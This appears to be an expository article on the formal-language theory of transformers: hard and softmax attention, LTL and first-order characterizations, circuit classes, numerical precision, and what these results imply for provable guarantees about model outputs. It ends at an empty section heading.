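# Can logical characterizations of transformers support formal guarantees about model behavior?

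## What does it mean to describe a transformer by a logic?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols by passing information between positions in the sequence. Essentially all large language models in use today are built on transformers. Their behavior depends on billions of numerical weights set during training, and there is no general way to tell from those weights what a model will do on an input that nobody has tried.

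Logicians, automata theorists and computational linguists treat a transformer as a device that accepts some strings and rejects others, and they prove which sets of strings each type of transformer can recognize. They often express the answer as a logic, meaning a notation with exact rules for when a formula is true of a string. If every transformer of some type corresponds to a formula of some logic, then facts about the logic carry over to the transformers. For instance, logicians may already know that no formula can express a certain property, or that an algorithm can decide whether two formulas agree on every string. Such results are relevant to people who want formal guarantees about AI systems, backed by a proof that covers every possible input.

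### A transformer as a recognizer of strings

A language is any set of strings over a finite alphabet. In a deployed model the alphabet's symbols are tokens (words or pieces of words), while the theorems mostly use small alphabets such as {a, b} or {0, 1}. A recognizer is a machine that takes a string and answers yes or no, and the strings it accepts form the language it recognizes. Formal language theory studies recognizers, but experiments often test next-symbol prediction, a mismatch that *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* criticizes. In theory, next-token prediction is easy to restate as recognition. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, begin with a function that maps a string to one next token. For each token t, the strings after which the model produces t form a language. A model with 50,000 tokens that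 always picks the most likely one therefore defines 50,000 languages.

We describe the computation in slightly simplified notation from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). An input layer replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and adds a second vector, the position encoding, that depends on the token's position. A fixed number of layers, each with an attention step and a position-wise step, then update the vectors.

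In the attention step, the layer multiplies the vector at each position i by three learned matrices, which gives a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). Position i scores every position j by

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m)).

Position i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ α(i, j) v(j), multiplied by another learned matrix. A layer usually runs several such attention heads in parallel, sums their outputs, and adds the total to the vector already at position i, so older information stays available.

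The position-wise step applies a small feed-forward network to each vector separately, so it moves no information between positions. The network maps x to W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and the layer again adds the result to x. This is enough to compute Boolean operations. If p and q are each 0 or 1, then 1 − p computes "not p" and p + ReLU(q − p) computes "p or q". Real models also rescale their vectors between steps (layer normalization). Many theorems leave this out, although Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that it can change the results drastically depending on how one models it.

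Without position encodings or masking, a transformer that accepts a string also accepts every rearrangement of it, because the attention formula does not depend on order. For position encodings, theorists have used the sine and cosine waves of the original design, simple functions such as i/n or 1/i (where i is the position and n is the input length), and sometimes arbitrary functions of i and n. Causal masking sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight becomes zero. Models that generate text use causal masking. Some theorems use strict masking, which also prevents a position from attending to itself.

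The output layer computes a weighted sum of the entries in the vector at the last position and accepts the input if the sum is at least zero. All of this happens in one forward pass. A model that writes intermediate tokens and then processes them runs many forward passes, which changes the analysis a great deal.

The theorems allow inputs of any length, although every real model has a maximum input length. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is because under a fixed maximum every language is finite, and many distinctions between classes of languages disappear. Once lengths are unbounded, a theorem also has to state how many bits each number inside the network may use, and the results differ sharply depending on whether that number of bits is fixed or grows with the input length.

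### Three kinds of attention

The exponentials in softmax are awkward to reason about, so theorists often replace softmax with a simpler rule. Suppose a position's attention scores for four others are 2, 5, 5 and 1. Softmax attention gives them weights of about 0.024, 0.484, 0.484 and 0.009. Average hard attention divides the weight equally among the highest scores, giving 0, ½, ½ and 0. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on one highest-scoring position and breaks ties by a fixed rule. If the rule picks the leftmost, the weights are 0, 1, 0 and 0.

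Average hard attention is the limit of softmax as the gaps between scores grow. Multiplying the four scores by three leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the softmax weight outside the two top positions. Unique hard attention is a cruder approximation. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, call it a stepping-stone towards real transformers and point to evidence that trained models often concentrate their attention on very few positions. The practical difference is in counting, because an average over many positions carries information about proportions, such as the share of symbols so far that were b, while a copy from a single position does not.

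### Formulas that describe sets of strings

First-order logic treats a string as a row of positions. Variables x, y and z stand for positions, a(x) is true if position x holds the symbol a, and x < y if x comes before y. With "and", "or", "not", "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃), one can write that every b comes right after an a:

∀x ( b(x) → ∃y ( y < x ∧ a(y) ∧ ¬∃z ( y < z ∧ z < x ) ) )

The formula "for every position x that holds a b, some earlier position y holds an a, and no position z lies between them" is true of the string abaab and false of abba. It describes a language, the set of strings of which it is true.

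Linear temporal logic (LTL) does without variables. Each formula is true or false at each position, and the operators refer to other positions relative to the current one. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, "φ since ψ" is true at position i if ψ is true at some earlier position j and φ is true at every position strictly between j and i. The operator "until" is its mirror image for later positions. Now take "false since a". Nothing satisfies "false", so no position can lie in between, and the formula is true exactly when the previous symbol is an a. That gives a name for a violation:

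bad = b ∧ ¬(false since a)

A string belongs to the language of an LTL formula if the formula is true at the last position. "Every b comes right after an a" therefore becomes

¬bad ∧ ¬(true since bad),

in words: no violation here and none earlier. On abba, "bad" is true at the third position, hence "true since bad" is true at the fourth, and the string fails. Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that LTL and first-order logic with order describe the same languages.

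LTL is a natural match for transformers because an LTL formula has a truth value at every position and a transformer has a vector at every position. A two-layer transformer with unique hard attention, strict masking and ties going to the right can evaluate the example formula. In the first layer, every position gives all earlier positions the same score, so the tie-breaking rule selects the one immediately before, and the head copies a 1 if that position holds an a. The first position has nothing to attend to and receives zero. The feed-forward network combines the copied value with the current symbol to compute "bad". In the second layer, each position scores earlier positions by their value of "bad" and copies the value of the highest-scoring one, which is 1 exactly if there was a violation earlier. The output layer accepts if the last position has neither a violation of its own nor a copied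 one. The layers evaluate the formula from the inside out, with one attention head for each "since".

The languages that LTL can define are the star-free languages. They form part of the regular languages, which are those that a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory) can recognize. They are called star-free because they can be built from the empty set and single symbols using union, concatenation (a string from one set followed by a string from another) and complement (everything not in the set), without the star, the operation "repeat any number of times". The running example is star-free because, over the alphabet {a, b}, it is the complement of the set of strings that begin with b or contain bb. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on also form a star-free language, despite the repetition, but the strings with an even number of a's do not. *Putting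 Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes the distinction informally, saying that star-free languages can capture the order of events in a string but no periodic counting.

### Circuits and their classes

A second yardstick comes from circuit complexity. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops that takes a string of n bits and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, recognizing a language takes a family of circuits, one for each n. Three classes matter here, all with sizes that grow at most polynomially in n:

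- AC0: constant depth, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs.
- TC0: the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1: depth proportional to the logarithm of n, with gates that take at most two inputs.

A transformer resembles a circuit because it has the same number of layers however long the input is, and all positions within a layer compute in parallel. The usual proof that a type of transformer lies within a class, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and connects them. Picking one highest-scoring position requires only AND, OR and NOT gates, while averaging over positions requires majority gates.

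A family of circuits, with one circuit for each input length n, can recognize an undecidable language if each circuit can be chosen arbitrarily. For example, given a set of numbers that no program can decide, the circuit for length n can be one that always outputs 1 if n is in the set and one that always outputs 0 if it is not. These circuits have constant depth, but the language they recognize is undecidable. Uniformity rules this out by requiring that a simple machine can work out the circuit for length n. The standard requirement, DLOGTIME-uniformity, is that the machine can answer questions such as "does gate 17 feed gate 40?" in time logarithmic in n. Transformers can have a similar problem, because an arbitrary position encoding may contain information about n that no program could compute.

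AC0 is contained in TC0, and TC0 in NC1. For uniform circuits, NC1 is contained in L, the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory, and L is contained in P, the class solvable in polynomial time. Only the first of these containments is known to be strict. Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from NC1, or even from P, although most complexity theorists believe it does. According to Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, brought no technique for separating ordinary classes like these.

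Circuits and logics are two notations for much the same thing, and descriptive complexity is the study of how they correspond. For example, the formula for "every b comes right after an a" can be turned into a circuit for each input length n. "For every x" becomes an AND gate with n inputs, one for each position, and "there is a y" becomes an OR gate with n inputs. A comparison such as y < z does not depend on the input symbols, so its value is a constant in the circuit. The formula's three nested quantifiers give a circuit of roughly n³ gates whose depth is the same for every n, which puts the language in AC0.

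First-order logic with order cannot define every language in AC0. Adding the predicate BIT(x, y), which is true if the y-th binary digit of the number x is 1, makes the logic match uniform AC0 exactly. Also adding a quantifier "for at least half of all positions x" makes it match uniform TC0 exactly. Strobl and colleagues give the rule of thumb that new gates correspond to new quantifiers, and less uniformity corresponds to more predicates about the numbering of positions. They explain that researchers keep both notations because circuits look more like transformers, but a logic is easier to trim, one quantifier or predicate at a time, until it fits a given type of transformer exactly.

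### Four test problems

The same few languages recur throughout this literature because each marks a boundary.

PARITY is the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s. A two-state automaton recognizes it by switching state at every 1, but PARITY is not star-free, and researchers proved in the 1980s that it is not in AC0. MAJORITY is the set of bit strings in which more than half the bits are 1. It is also outside AC0, though a single majority gate nearly computes it.

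Dyck-1 is the set of correctly balanced strings of one kind of bracket, such as (())(). Counting is enough to check it. Write #[φ] for the number of positions so far at which φ is true. At the end of the string the condition is

#[open] = #[close] ∧ #[ #[close] > #[open] ] = 0,

that is, the totals agree, and at no point had more brackets closed than opened.

The S5 word problem is to decide whether a sequence of rearrangements of five objects puts every object back where it began. Each input symbol is one of the 120 possible rearrangements. An automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement, can solve it. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is complete for NC1, so every problem in NC1 reduces to it through AC0 circuits. If constant-depth circuits with majority gates could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Strobl and colleagues liken the problem to phrases like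 "the child of the enemy of Ann", where each step maps every person to another, and to benchmarks that test whether language models can track a changing situation.

| Problem | Finite automaton | AC0 | TC0 | NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | yes, 2 states | no | yes | yes |
| MAJORITY | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dyck-1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| S5 word problem | yes, 120 states | no | only if TC0 = NC1 | yes |

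This order of difficulty differs from the one in textbooks on grammars and automata, where the shuffle problem belongs to the simplest class and balanced brackets need a more powerful machine. Balanced brackets are easy for a device of fixed depth because it can do all the counting in parallel, while the shuffle problem seems to require sequential steps.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact characterizations

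An upper bound for a type of transformer is a class that contains every language those transformers can recognize. Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank proved in 2022 that transformers with unique hard attention recognize only languages in AC0, so they cannot recognize PARITY, MAJORITY or Dyck-1. An upper bound may be loose. For example, transformers with fixed-precision numbers recognize only languages in TC0, but they cannot recognize all of them, so *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* treats the circuit results as a ceiling on what transformers can do.

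A lower bound states that transformers of some type can recognize everything in a class. The proof usually constructs suitable weights by hand, which shows that such weights exist but not that training would find them.

An exact characterization gives both an upper and a lower bound on what a class of transformers can recognize. For example, Yang and colleagues proved that transformers with unique hard attention, strict causal masking and no position encodings recognize exactly the star-free languages. Exact characterizations are rarer than one-sided bounds, and each depends on its precise assumptions.

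Those assumptions caused some confusion in the early years. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that softmax transformers cannot generate PARITY, and two years later David Chiang and Peter Cholak built softmax transformers that recognize it. Both results are correct, because Hahn's proof relies on two conditions and each of Chiang and Cholak's two constructions does not meet one of them. Hahn assumed that the position-wise functions cannot amplify small differences without limit, and he required predictions to approach the true probabilities as strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak's first construction is right on every string but with little confidence. Their second can be made as confident as one likes, but it uses a form of layer normalization that can amplify differences without limit.

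Strobl and colleagues wrote their survey, published in a journal in 2024, largely to sort out such cases. It restated the known theorems using one set of definitions and listed the choices on which they differ, including attention, masking, position encodings, normalization and precision. The survey came out of a young community. FLaNN (Formal Languages and Neural Networks) began in 2021 as an online discussion group with weekly seminars. In October 2022 Gail Weiss, one of its organizers and a co-author of the survey, still described its chat group as small. By July 2025 there was a week-long event on the subject, *Theory of Neural Language Models*, at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings, and FLaNN was planning its first in-person workshop for 2026.

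### Three kinds of guarantee

People who hope to use these theorems for assurance may have quite different statements in mind. The differences are easiest to see when the quantifiers are written out. Below, M is a model, w is an input string, and M(w) is the model's output.

An impossibility guarantee is a theorem that every model M of a given type gets a task X wrong on some string w. Upper bounds provide such guarantees without anyone having to inspect a model's weights, because they cover all possible weights. However, the theorem may not show which strings a model gets wrong, or how many. For example, a model that always answers "no" fails to recognize PARITY but is still right on half of all bit strings of any given length. When the bound is TC0 and the task is the S5 word problem, the guarantee also depends on the unproved belief that TC0 and NC1 differ.

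A behavioral guarantee is a claim about one particular model M, that for every input w in some set, M(w) is not Y. Suppose Y is a forbidden token. The strings after which the model produces that token form a language, and the guarantee holds if this language shares no string with the given set of inputs. Verifying the guarantee therefore means checking whether a language is empty (does the model accept any string at all?) or whether one language contains another. An upper bound on the type of model does not settle this, since a type that cannot compute PARITY may still include models that constantly produce the forbidden token. A logic helps if an algorithm can answer such questions about its formulas and a procedure can turn the model's weights into a formula. Lin and Barcelo report that such an algorithm exists for masked transformers with unique hard attention and no position encodings,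 but that none can exist for transformers with average hard attention and no masking or position encodings. Someone must also define Y as an exact set of strings or outputs, which is easy for a forbidden token and hard for something like "misleading advice".

An equivalence guarantee establishes that M(w) = P(w) for every string w, where M is the model and P is a program or formula that people can read. Whatever one proves about P is then true of M as well. Agreement on a million test strings would not be enough, because the untested strings may be the ones that matter. An exact characterization covers both directions, from transformers to formulas and from formulas to transformers. An equivalence guarantee requires the first direction, with a workable procedure for finding the formula, because a proof that some formula exists does not tell us what the formula is. The second direction lets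 an engineer compile a known program into weights, which is useful for building test cases but does not help with a trained model. Even a correct procedure for turning a transformer into a formula may produce one too large for any person or solver to handle.

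## Which logic matches a transformer that attends to one position at a time?

Yang and colleagues prove constructively that strictly masked unique-hard-attention transformers without position encodings recognize exactly the star-free languages. They give one procedure that turns an LTL formula into weights and another that turns weights into a formula. Both go through B-RASP (Boolean RASP), a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

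### How an LTL formula becomes attention layers

A B-RASP program computes rows of bits, with one bit for each position of the input string. It starts with one row per symbol. For example, row a has a 1 wherever the string has an a. Each line of the program then adds a row. A position-wise operation combines earlier rows at the same position using "and", "or" and "not". An attention operation moves information between positions:

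P(i) := rightmost j [ j < i, S(j) ] V(j) : D(i)

For each position i, this operation finds the rightmost earlier position j where row S has a 1 and copies the bit V(j). If no such position exists, it uses the default bit D(i). The program accepts the string if its output row has a 1 at the last position.

The condition S may also compare position j with position i. Yang and colleagues use such a comparison to write a program for associative recall, a task that researchers link to in-context learning. In the string a3b2b1a2, the last digit follows an a, so the program looks up the digit that followed the previous a and outputs 3.

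To compile an LTL formula, one works from the inside out. "And", "or" and "not" become position-wise operations, and "φ since ψ" becomes a single attention operation:

P(i) := rightmost j [ j < i, ¬φ(j) ∨ ψ(j) ] ψ(j) : 0

Position i attends to the nearest earlier position where φ fails or ψ holds. If ψ holds there, then φ holds at every position in between, so "φ since ψ" is true at i. If ψ does not hold there, then φ fails there, so no earlier ψ can make the formula true at i.

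The next step turns the program into weights. Each row gets its own entry in the transformer's vectors, and feed-forward networks compute the position-wise operations. For an attention operation, the query and key vectors make the score 1 if S holds and 0 otherwise. A hard-attention head always copies something, even if every earlier position scores 0, so the construction makes the result the default, D(i), in that case. The first position has no earlier positions, so a separate flag makes the feed-forward network use the default there.

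### A worked example: (ab)+

The language (ab)+ consists of ab, abab, ababab and so on. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, define it in LTL by three conditions: the last symbol is b, every b comes right after an a, and every a except one at the start comes right after a b. With only two letters, the last condition means that no a comes right after another a. The formula is therefore

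bad = (b ∧ ¬(false since a)) ∨ (a ∧ (false since a))

accept = b ∧ ¬bad ∧ ¬(true since bad)

and it compiles to four lines:

```
prev(i)    := rightmost j [ j < i, true ]    a(j)   : 0
bad(i)     := (b(i) ∧ ¬prev(i)) ∨ (a(i) ∧ prev(i))
earlier(i) := rightmost j [ j < i, bad(j) ]  bad(j) : 0
out(i)     := b(i) ∧ ¬bad(i) ∧ ¬earlier(i)
```

The table gives the rows for abab, which is in the language, and abaab, which is not.

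| Row | a b a b | a b a a b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 |
| b | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 1 |
| prev | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 1 |
| bad | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| earlier | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 |
| out | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 |

The corresponding transformer has two layers with one head each. In the first layer, all scores are equal, so each position copies from its left neighbor. In the second layer, the last position of abaab gives the four positions before it the scores 0, 0, 0 and 1. It copies a 1 from the fourth position, which holds the second a of the pair, so the output bit is 0. The last position of abab gives the three positions before it the scores 0, 0 and 0. The tie goes to the third position, so the head copies a 0 and the output bit is 1. The output layer subtracts ½ from this bit, so the transformer outputs −½ for abaab and +½ for abab.

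### How weights become a formula

The opposite direction works because such a transformer can produce only finitely many different vectors, however long the input is. With a two-symbol alphabet, one head per layer and no position encodings, there are only two possible input vectors. After each layer, the vector at a position depends on its previous vector and the vector it copied, which is zero if there was nothing to attend to, so there are at most 2 × 3 = 6 vectors after the first layer, 6 × 7 = 42 after the second and 42 × 43 = 1,806 after the third. A fixed number of bits can therefore represent every vector and attention score exactly, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers.

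The translation gives each of these bits a row in a B-RASP program. For each possible score s, one attention operation checks that no earlier position scores more than s, and another fetches the value from the rightmost position that scores exactly s. Each attention operation then becomes an LTL formula:

(¬S since (S ∧ V)) ∨ (¬(true since S) ∧ D)

In words, either V holds at the nearest earlier position where S holds, or S holds at no earlier position and D holds. The procedure works for every transformer of this type, but Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the formula can be exponentially larger than the transformer.

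Because the two notations match, existing theorems about LTL also apply to transformers. For example, deeper nesting of "since" always allows LTL to express more languages, so adding a layer always allows transformers to recognize more languages, and no fixed number of layers is enough for all the star-free ones. Transformers with k layers can check whether a string over {a, b, c} has k a's in a row after every c is deleted, but those with k − 1 layers cannot.

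Strict masking stops a position from attending to itself, which standard transformers allow. Yang and colleagues show that hard-attention transformers are weaker without strict masking. They can then recognize only those star-free languages in which repeating a symbol immediately after itself never changes whether a string is in the language. This excludes (ab)+, which contains ab but not aab. In the worked example, the first-layer head would copy from its own position instead of its left neighbor.

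### Ties and the direction of masking

The worked example also depends on ties going to the rightmost position. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unique Hard Attention* that causally masked transformers become strictly weaker if ties go to the leftmost position instead.

If a head breaks ties to the right, position i attends to the nearest earlier position that has some property S, and the result changes as i moves along the string. If it breaks ties to the left, every position after the first S attends to that first S. Such a head cannot read the previous symbol, because it would need a property that, for every i, holds at position i − 1 and nowhere before it. Heads that break ties to the right can imitate the leftmost rule in two steps, by first marking every position that has an S before it and then attending to the S without a mark.

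The matching logic's only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". It defines the languages that can be recognized by an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. This excludes languages defined by which symbols are adjacent, brackets nested to a limited depth, and (ab)+, whose automaton has to alternate between two states. Transformers of this type can still check how a string begins, or whether certain symbols occur in a certain order, even with other symbols between them.

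For attention to later positions, the same results hold with left and right swapped, so the important distinction is whether a tie goes to the nearest or the farthest position.

| Positions a head may attend to | Ties go to | Equivalent logic |
|---|---|---|
| earlier | the right (nearest) | full LTL |
| earlier | the left (farthest) | LTL with only "at some earlier position" |
| later | the left (nearest) | full LTL |
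| later | the right (farthest) | LTL with only "at some later position" |

Jerad and colleagues consider the version with "at some earlier position" the better model of real transformers, because softmax attention with fixed precision has the same power. They add that training hard-attention transformers is infeasible in practice because the attention is discrete. The translation into LTL therefore does not apply directly to models trained with softmax.

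### What position encodings add

Position encodings can give every position its own starting vector, and then the number of possible vectors is no longer fixed. If the encoding takes only finitely many values, the exact match still holds once LTL is extended with unary numerical predicates, which are statements about a position's number, such as "i is even". Sine and cosine encodings with rational frequencies take finitely many values. Yang and colleagues show that with these encodings, masked hard-attention transformers recognize exactly the regular languages in AC0. These include the language of even-length strings of a's, which is not star-free. The original transformer used irrational frequencies, so this result does not cover it.

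*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proves, by counting vectors, that these transformers recognize only languages in AC0, even with arbitrary encodings. A string of 1,000 symbols over two letters allows at most 2,000 different vectors at the input. With one head, each layer at most squares this number, giving at most 4 million vectors after one layer and 16 trillion after two. Identifying a vector therefore takes at most 11 bits at the input, 22 after one layer and 44 after two. Because the number of layers is fixed, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length n.

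A function of c · log n bits has a truth table with about n^c rows, so a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can look up any such function. The circuit computes the scores and the final output this way. For each head, it then finds the leftmost position with the highest score. It compares all pairs of scores in parallel, uses an AND gate at each position to test whether that position's score is at least as high as all others, and uses another to test that no position further left also has the highest score. A last group of gates copies the selected position's vector. Hao and colleagues observe that the argument does not extend to average hard attention, because an average over an arbitrary subset of positions can take exponentially many values.

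*Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) establishes a lower bound by showing that hard-attention transformers with suitable position encodings recognize every language definable in first-order logic with order and arbitrary unary numerical predicates. One such language is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, since a formula can use a predicate that is true only at the midpoint to require a's up to there and b's afterwards. The construction uses no masking. It gives position i an angle proportional to 1 − 2^(−i), so that among later positions the nearest one gets the highest score. The angles soon become too close together for a computer with a fixed number of bits to distinguish.

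This logic does not capture everything such a transformer can recognize. One counterexample is the set of palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, which Hao and colleagues recognize with two layers. An end marker $ stands at position n. In the first layer, each position i attends to its mirror image, position n − i, and records whether the two symbols differ. In the second layer, the last position attends to a position that recorded a difference, if there is one. On abcca$, positions 2 and 4 hold b and c, so the transformer rejects. Their model allows arbitrary scoring functions, but an ordinary dot product is enough here. The query (1, 2(n − i)) and the key (−j², j) give the score −j² + 2(n − i)j, which is highest at j = n − i.

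No formula limited to unary predicates can recognize palindromes. Such predicates only attach labels to positions, so the formula is equivalent to a finite automaton that reads each symbol together with its label. If the string is long enough, there are more possible first halves than the automaton has states, so two different first halves must lead to the same state. When both are followed by the mirror image of one of them, the automaton accepts both strings or rejects both, although only one is a palindrome. The transformer avoids this problem because its attention score relates two positions.

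So hard-attention transformers can recognize palindromes, which no finite automaton can, but not PARITY, for which two states are enough.

### Why PARITY and MAJORITY fall outside

Both languages lie outside AC0, so the upper bound excludes them. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gives an earlier argument that makes the reason easier to see. For any hard-attention transformer and any sufficiently long input, one can fix a small share of the symbols, say a tenth, so that its heads attend to them. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with the length, and ignores the rest. Flipping one of the ignored symbols changes the parity but not the output. Switching them all from 0 to 1 changes the majority, and again the output stays the same.

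The argument does not apply to the language of strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's, because a single a in the second half is enough to reject a string. It does apply to some languages in AC0, so the AC0 bound is not tight. Some families of AC0 circuits accept every string with at least two thirds 1s and reject every string with at most one third, and Barceló and colleagues show that no hard-attention transformer recognizes the language of such a family.

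The failure on MAJORITY comes from hard attention. A softmax head that gives every position the same score computes the share of 1s, and the output layer only has to compare that share with ½. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) cites earlier work in which transformers solve counting tasks with this kind of uniform attention. Trained transformers can also learn MAJORITY, so it would be wrong to conclude from the AC0 theorem that a deployed model cannot compute it.

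The AC0 theorem does not show that transformers in general are unable to compute PARITY, because Barceló and colleagues prove that average hard attention can recognize it with suitable position encodings, and softmax constructions exist as well. However, Chiang and Cholak's softmax constructions either have little confidence or amplify small differences without limit. Under uniform attention, flipping one of n bits changes the average by only 1/n, yet for PARITY every flip must reverse the answer. MAJORITY has this problem only on strings that are almost evenly split. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn PARITY, and they argue that unique hard attention is more realistic in this respect than the softmax constructions.

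## What can a softmax transformer express when its numbers have a fixed number of bits?

Deployed transformers use softmax attention, and how much a softmax average can tell the network depends on how precisely the machine stores it.

Researchers commonly make one of three assumptions about precision. Under arbitrary precision, numbers are exact. Under log precision, the number of bits is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store a position or a count. An input of a million tokens gets twice as many bits per number as an input of a thousand. Under fixed precision, the number of bits stays the same however long the input is. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, researchers widely regard arbitrary precision as unrealistic and often choose log precision. Fixed precision is closest to hardware, because a chip uses 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of the prompt's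 length.

### How rounding weakens softmax

Suppose a head attends equally to n positions, and all but one of them hold the letter b. The share of b's is 1 − 1/n, and the network has to distinguish this from 1 to detect the exception. The format bfloat16 (bf16), which is common in AI hardware, has 8 significant binary digits. Between ½ and 1, neighboring bf16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so the largest one below 1 is 255/256. Standard rounding takes the halfway point, 511/512, up to 1, so 1 − 1/n becomes 1 once n reaches 512. With 32-bit floating point, which has 24 significant binary digits, the same thing happens at n = 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million. Real systems mix formats, for example by adding numbers in 32 bits and storing the result in 16, so there is no single length at which a model loses the distinction.

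The network could measure the share of other symbols instead, which is 1/n. Floating-point numbers lie much closer together near zero, so 1/n remains distinguishable from 0 for much larger n. But every format has a smallest positive number, and attention weights well below it round to zero. Because softmax weights sum to one, only a limited number of them can be nonzero. Li and Cotterell (2025) call this limit the maximum attention span in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*. They calculate it as 1 divided by the smallest positive number. In 32-bit floating point it is about 7 × 10⁴⁴ positions. In half precision, a 16-bit format with a narrower range than bf16, it is about 17 million.

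No real input has 10⁴⁴ tokens, but the limit matters for theorems that cover strings of every length.

### An exact match with "at some earlier position"

Li and Cotterell prove that transformers with softmax attention, fixed precision, strict causal masking and no position encodings recognize exactly the languages definable in LTL with a single temporal operator, "earlier φ", which means that φ is true at some earlier position. Jerad and colleagues matched the same logic to hard attention that breaks ties to the left. The transformer gives its answer at an end marker after the string, and the formula is evaluated there too, so "earlier a" defines the strings that contain an a.

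To turn a transformer into a formula, the proof takes each entry of the vectors and each value the number format allows, and writes a formula that is true exactly where the entry has that value. Position-wise steps are easy, since a finite table covers all combinations of inputs. Attention is harder because it adds up contributions from any number of positions. The formula handles this by counting up to a threshold. For example, "at least two earlier a's" is

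earlier (a ∧ earlier a),

and each further a takes one more level of nesting.

Softmax needs two sums. The first is its denominator, which adds only non-negative numbers and so cannot fall back once it has grown. In a toy format whose only non-negative values are 0, 1 and ∞, the sum is 0 if no position contributes, 1 if exactly one position contributes a 1, and ∞ in all other cases. The second is the weighted sum of the values, which can include negative terms. Only a limited number of weights are nonzero, however, so a formula can list all the cases. (In real arithmetic the order of the additions can also change the rounded result.)

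The resulting formula can be enormous. Counting to m takes m nested operators in this translation, and with 32-bit numbers m can be as large as the attention span, 7 × 10⁴⁴. The proof gives a procedure for finding the formula, but nobody could carry it out for a real model.

In the other direction, the proof builds a transformer from a formula. To compute "earlier ψ", a head attends equally to all earlier positions where ψ is true and copies a 1 from them. This fails if there are more such positions than the attention span allows, because all the weights then round to zero. Li and Cotterell repair the error with a second layer. Their example uses an attention span of just one position:

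| Row | Values at positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| ψ | 1 0 1 0 1 |
| first head | 0 1 1 0 0 |
| ψ and first head | 0 0 1 0 0 |
| second head | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| first head or second head | 0 1 1 1 1 |

The first head is wrong at positions 4 and 5, which both have two earlier matches. The third row marks positions where ψ is true and the first head still works. The number of these positions never exceeds the attention span, so the second head can detect them reliably. Combining the two heads gives the right answer at every position. The construction also works with layer normalization, because the proof stores the negative of every entry next to it to cancel the normalization's effect.

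### Automata that never go back

As with leftmost hard attention, the matching automata never return to a state they have left. An automaton for "an a, and later a b" moves from "no a yet" to "a seen" to "b seen after a", and then stays there. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, explain this by the cache in which a running model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens. The model adds entries to this cache but never removes any, so it cannot return to an earlier state.

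Henry and colleagues use this to compare two fixed-precision transformers. A single automaton of this kind can track whether the two models have disagreed so far on the string. Its only loops go from a state to itself, so the chain of states it can pass through has a maximum length, and they calculate an upper bound C on that length. If the two models agree on every string of length up to C, they agree on every string.

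In principle, a finite test could therefore show that a fixed-precision transformer is equivalent to a reference model of the same type, but C is far too large for this to be practical. Henry and colleagues prove that any such bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the format can represent, which is about four billion for 32 bits. The number of strings to test, in turn, grows exponentially with their length. They acknowledge that their results do not yet give realistic numbers for specific models.

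### Why hard attention is stronger here

Softmax attention can compute proportions, but at fixed precision and without position encodings it is strictly weaker than unique hard attention that breaks ties to the right. The scores can take only finitely many values, so in a long string many positions will share the highest score. Hard attention uses the tie-breaking rule to pick the most recent of them, which is what the operator "since" requires. Softmax gives them all the same weight and so loses their order. Li and Cotterell show that average hard attention has the same problem and exactly the same power as softmax.

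Their proof shows that a formula with at most K nested operators cannot distinguish K repetitions of ab from the same string with one more a at the end. For K = 2, the strings are abab and ababa. Both contain an a with nothing before it, a b with only a's before it, an a with both letters before it and a b with both letters before it. Two nested operators cannot express anything beyond this. A third separates the two strings, because only ababa contains a b, a later b and then an a. But three nested operators cannot distinguish ababab from abababa, and every formula in this logic fails on some such pair. One string in each pair ends in b and the other ends in a, so no formula in this logic defines "ends in b".

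Position encodings can make a transformer more expressive. At fixed precision, every encoding takes only finitely many values, so it again adds unary predicates to the logic. Encodings that depend on the distance between two positions add predicates about pairs of positions. Li and Cotterell left the question of which predicates the common encodings provide for later work.

### Experiments on both sides of the boundary

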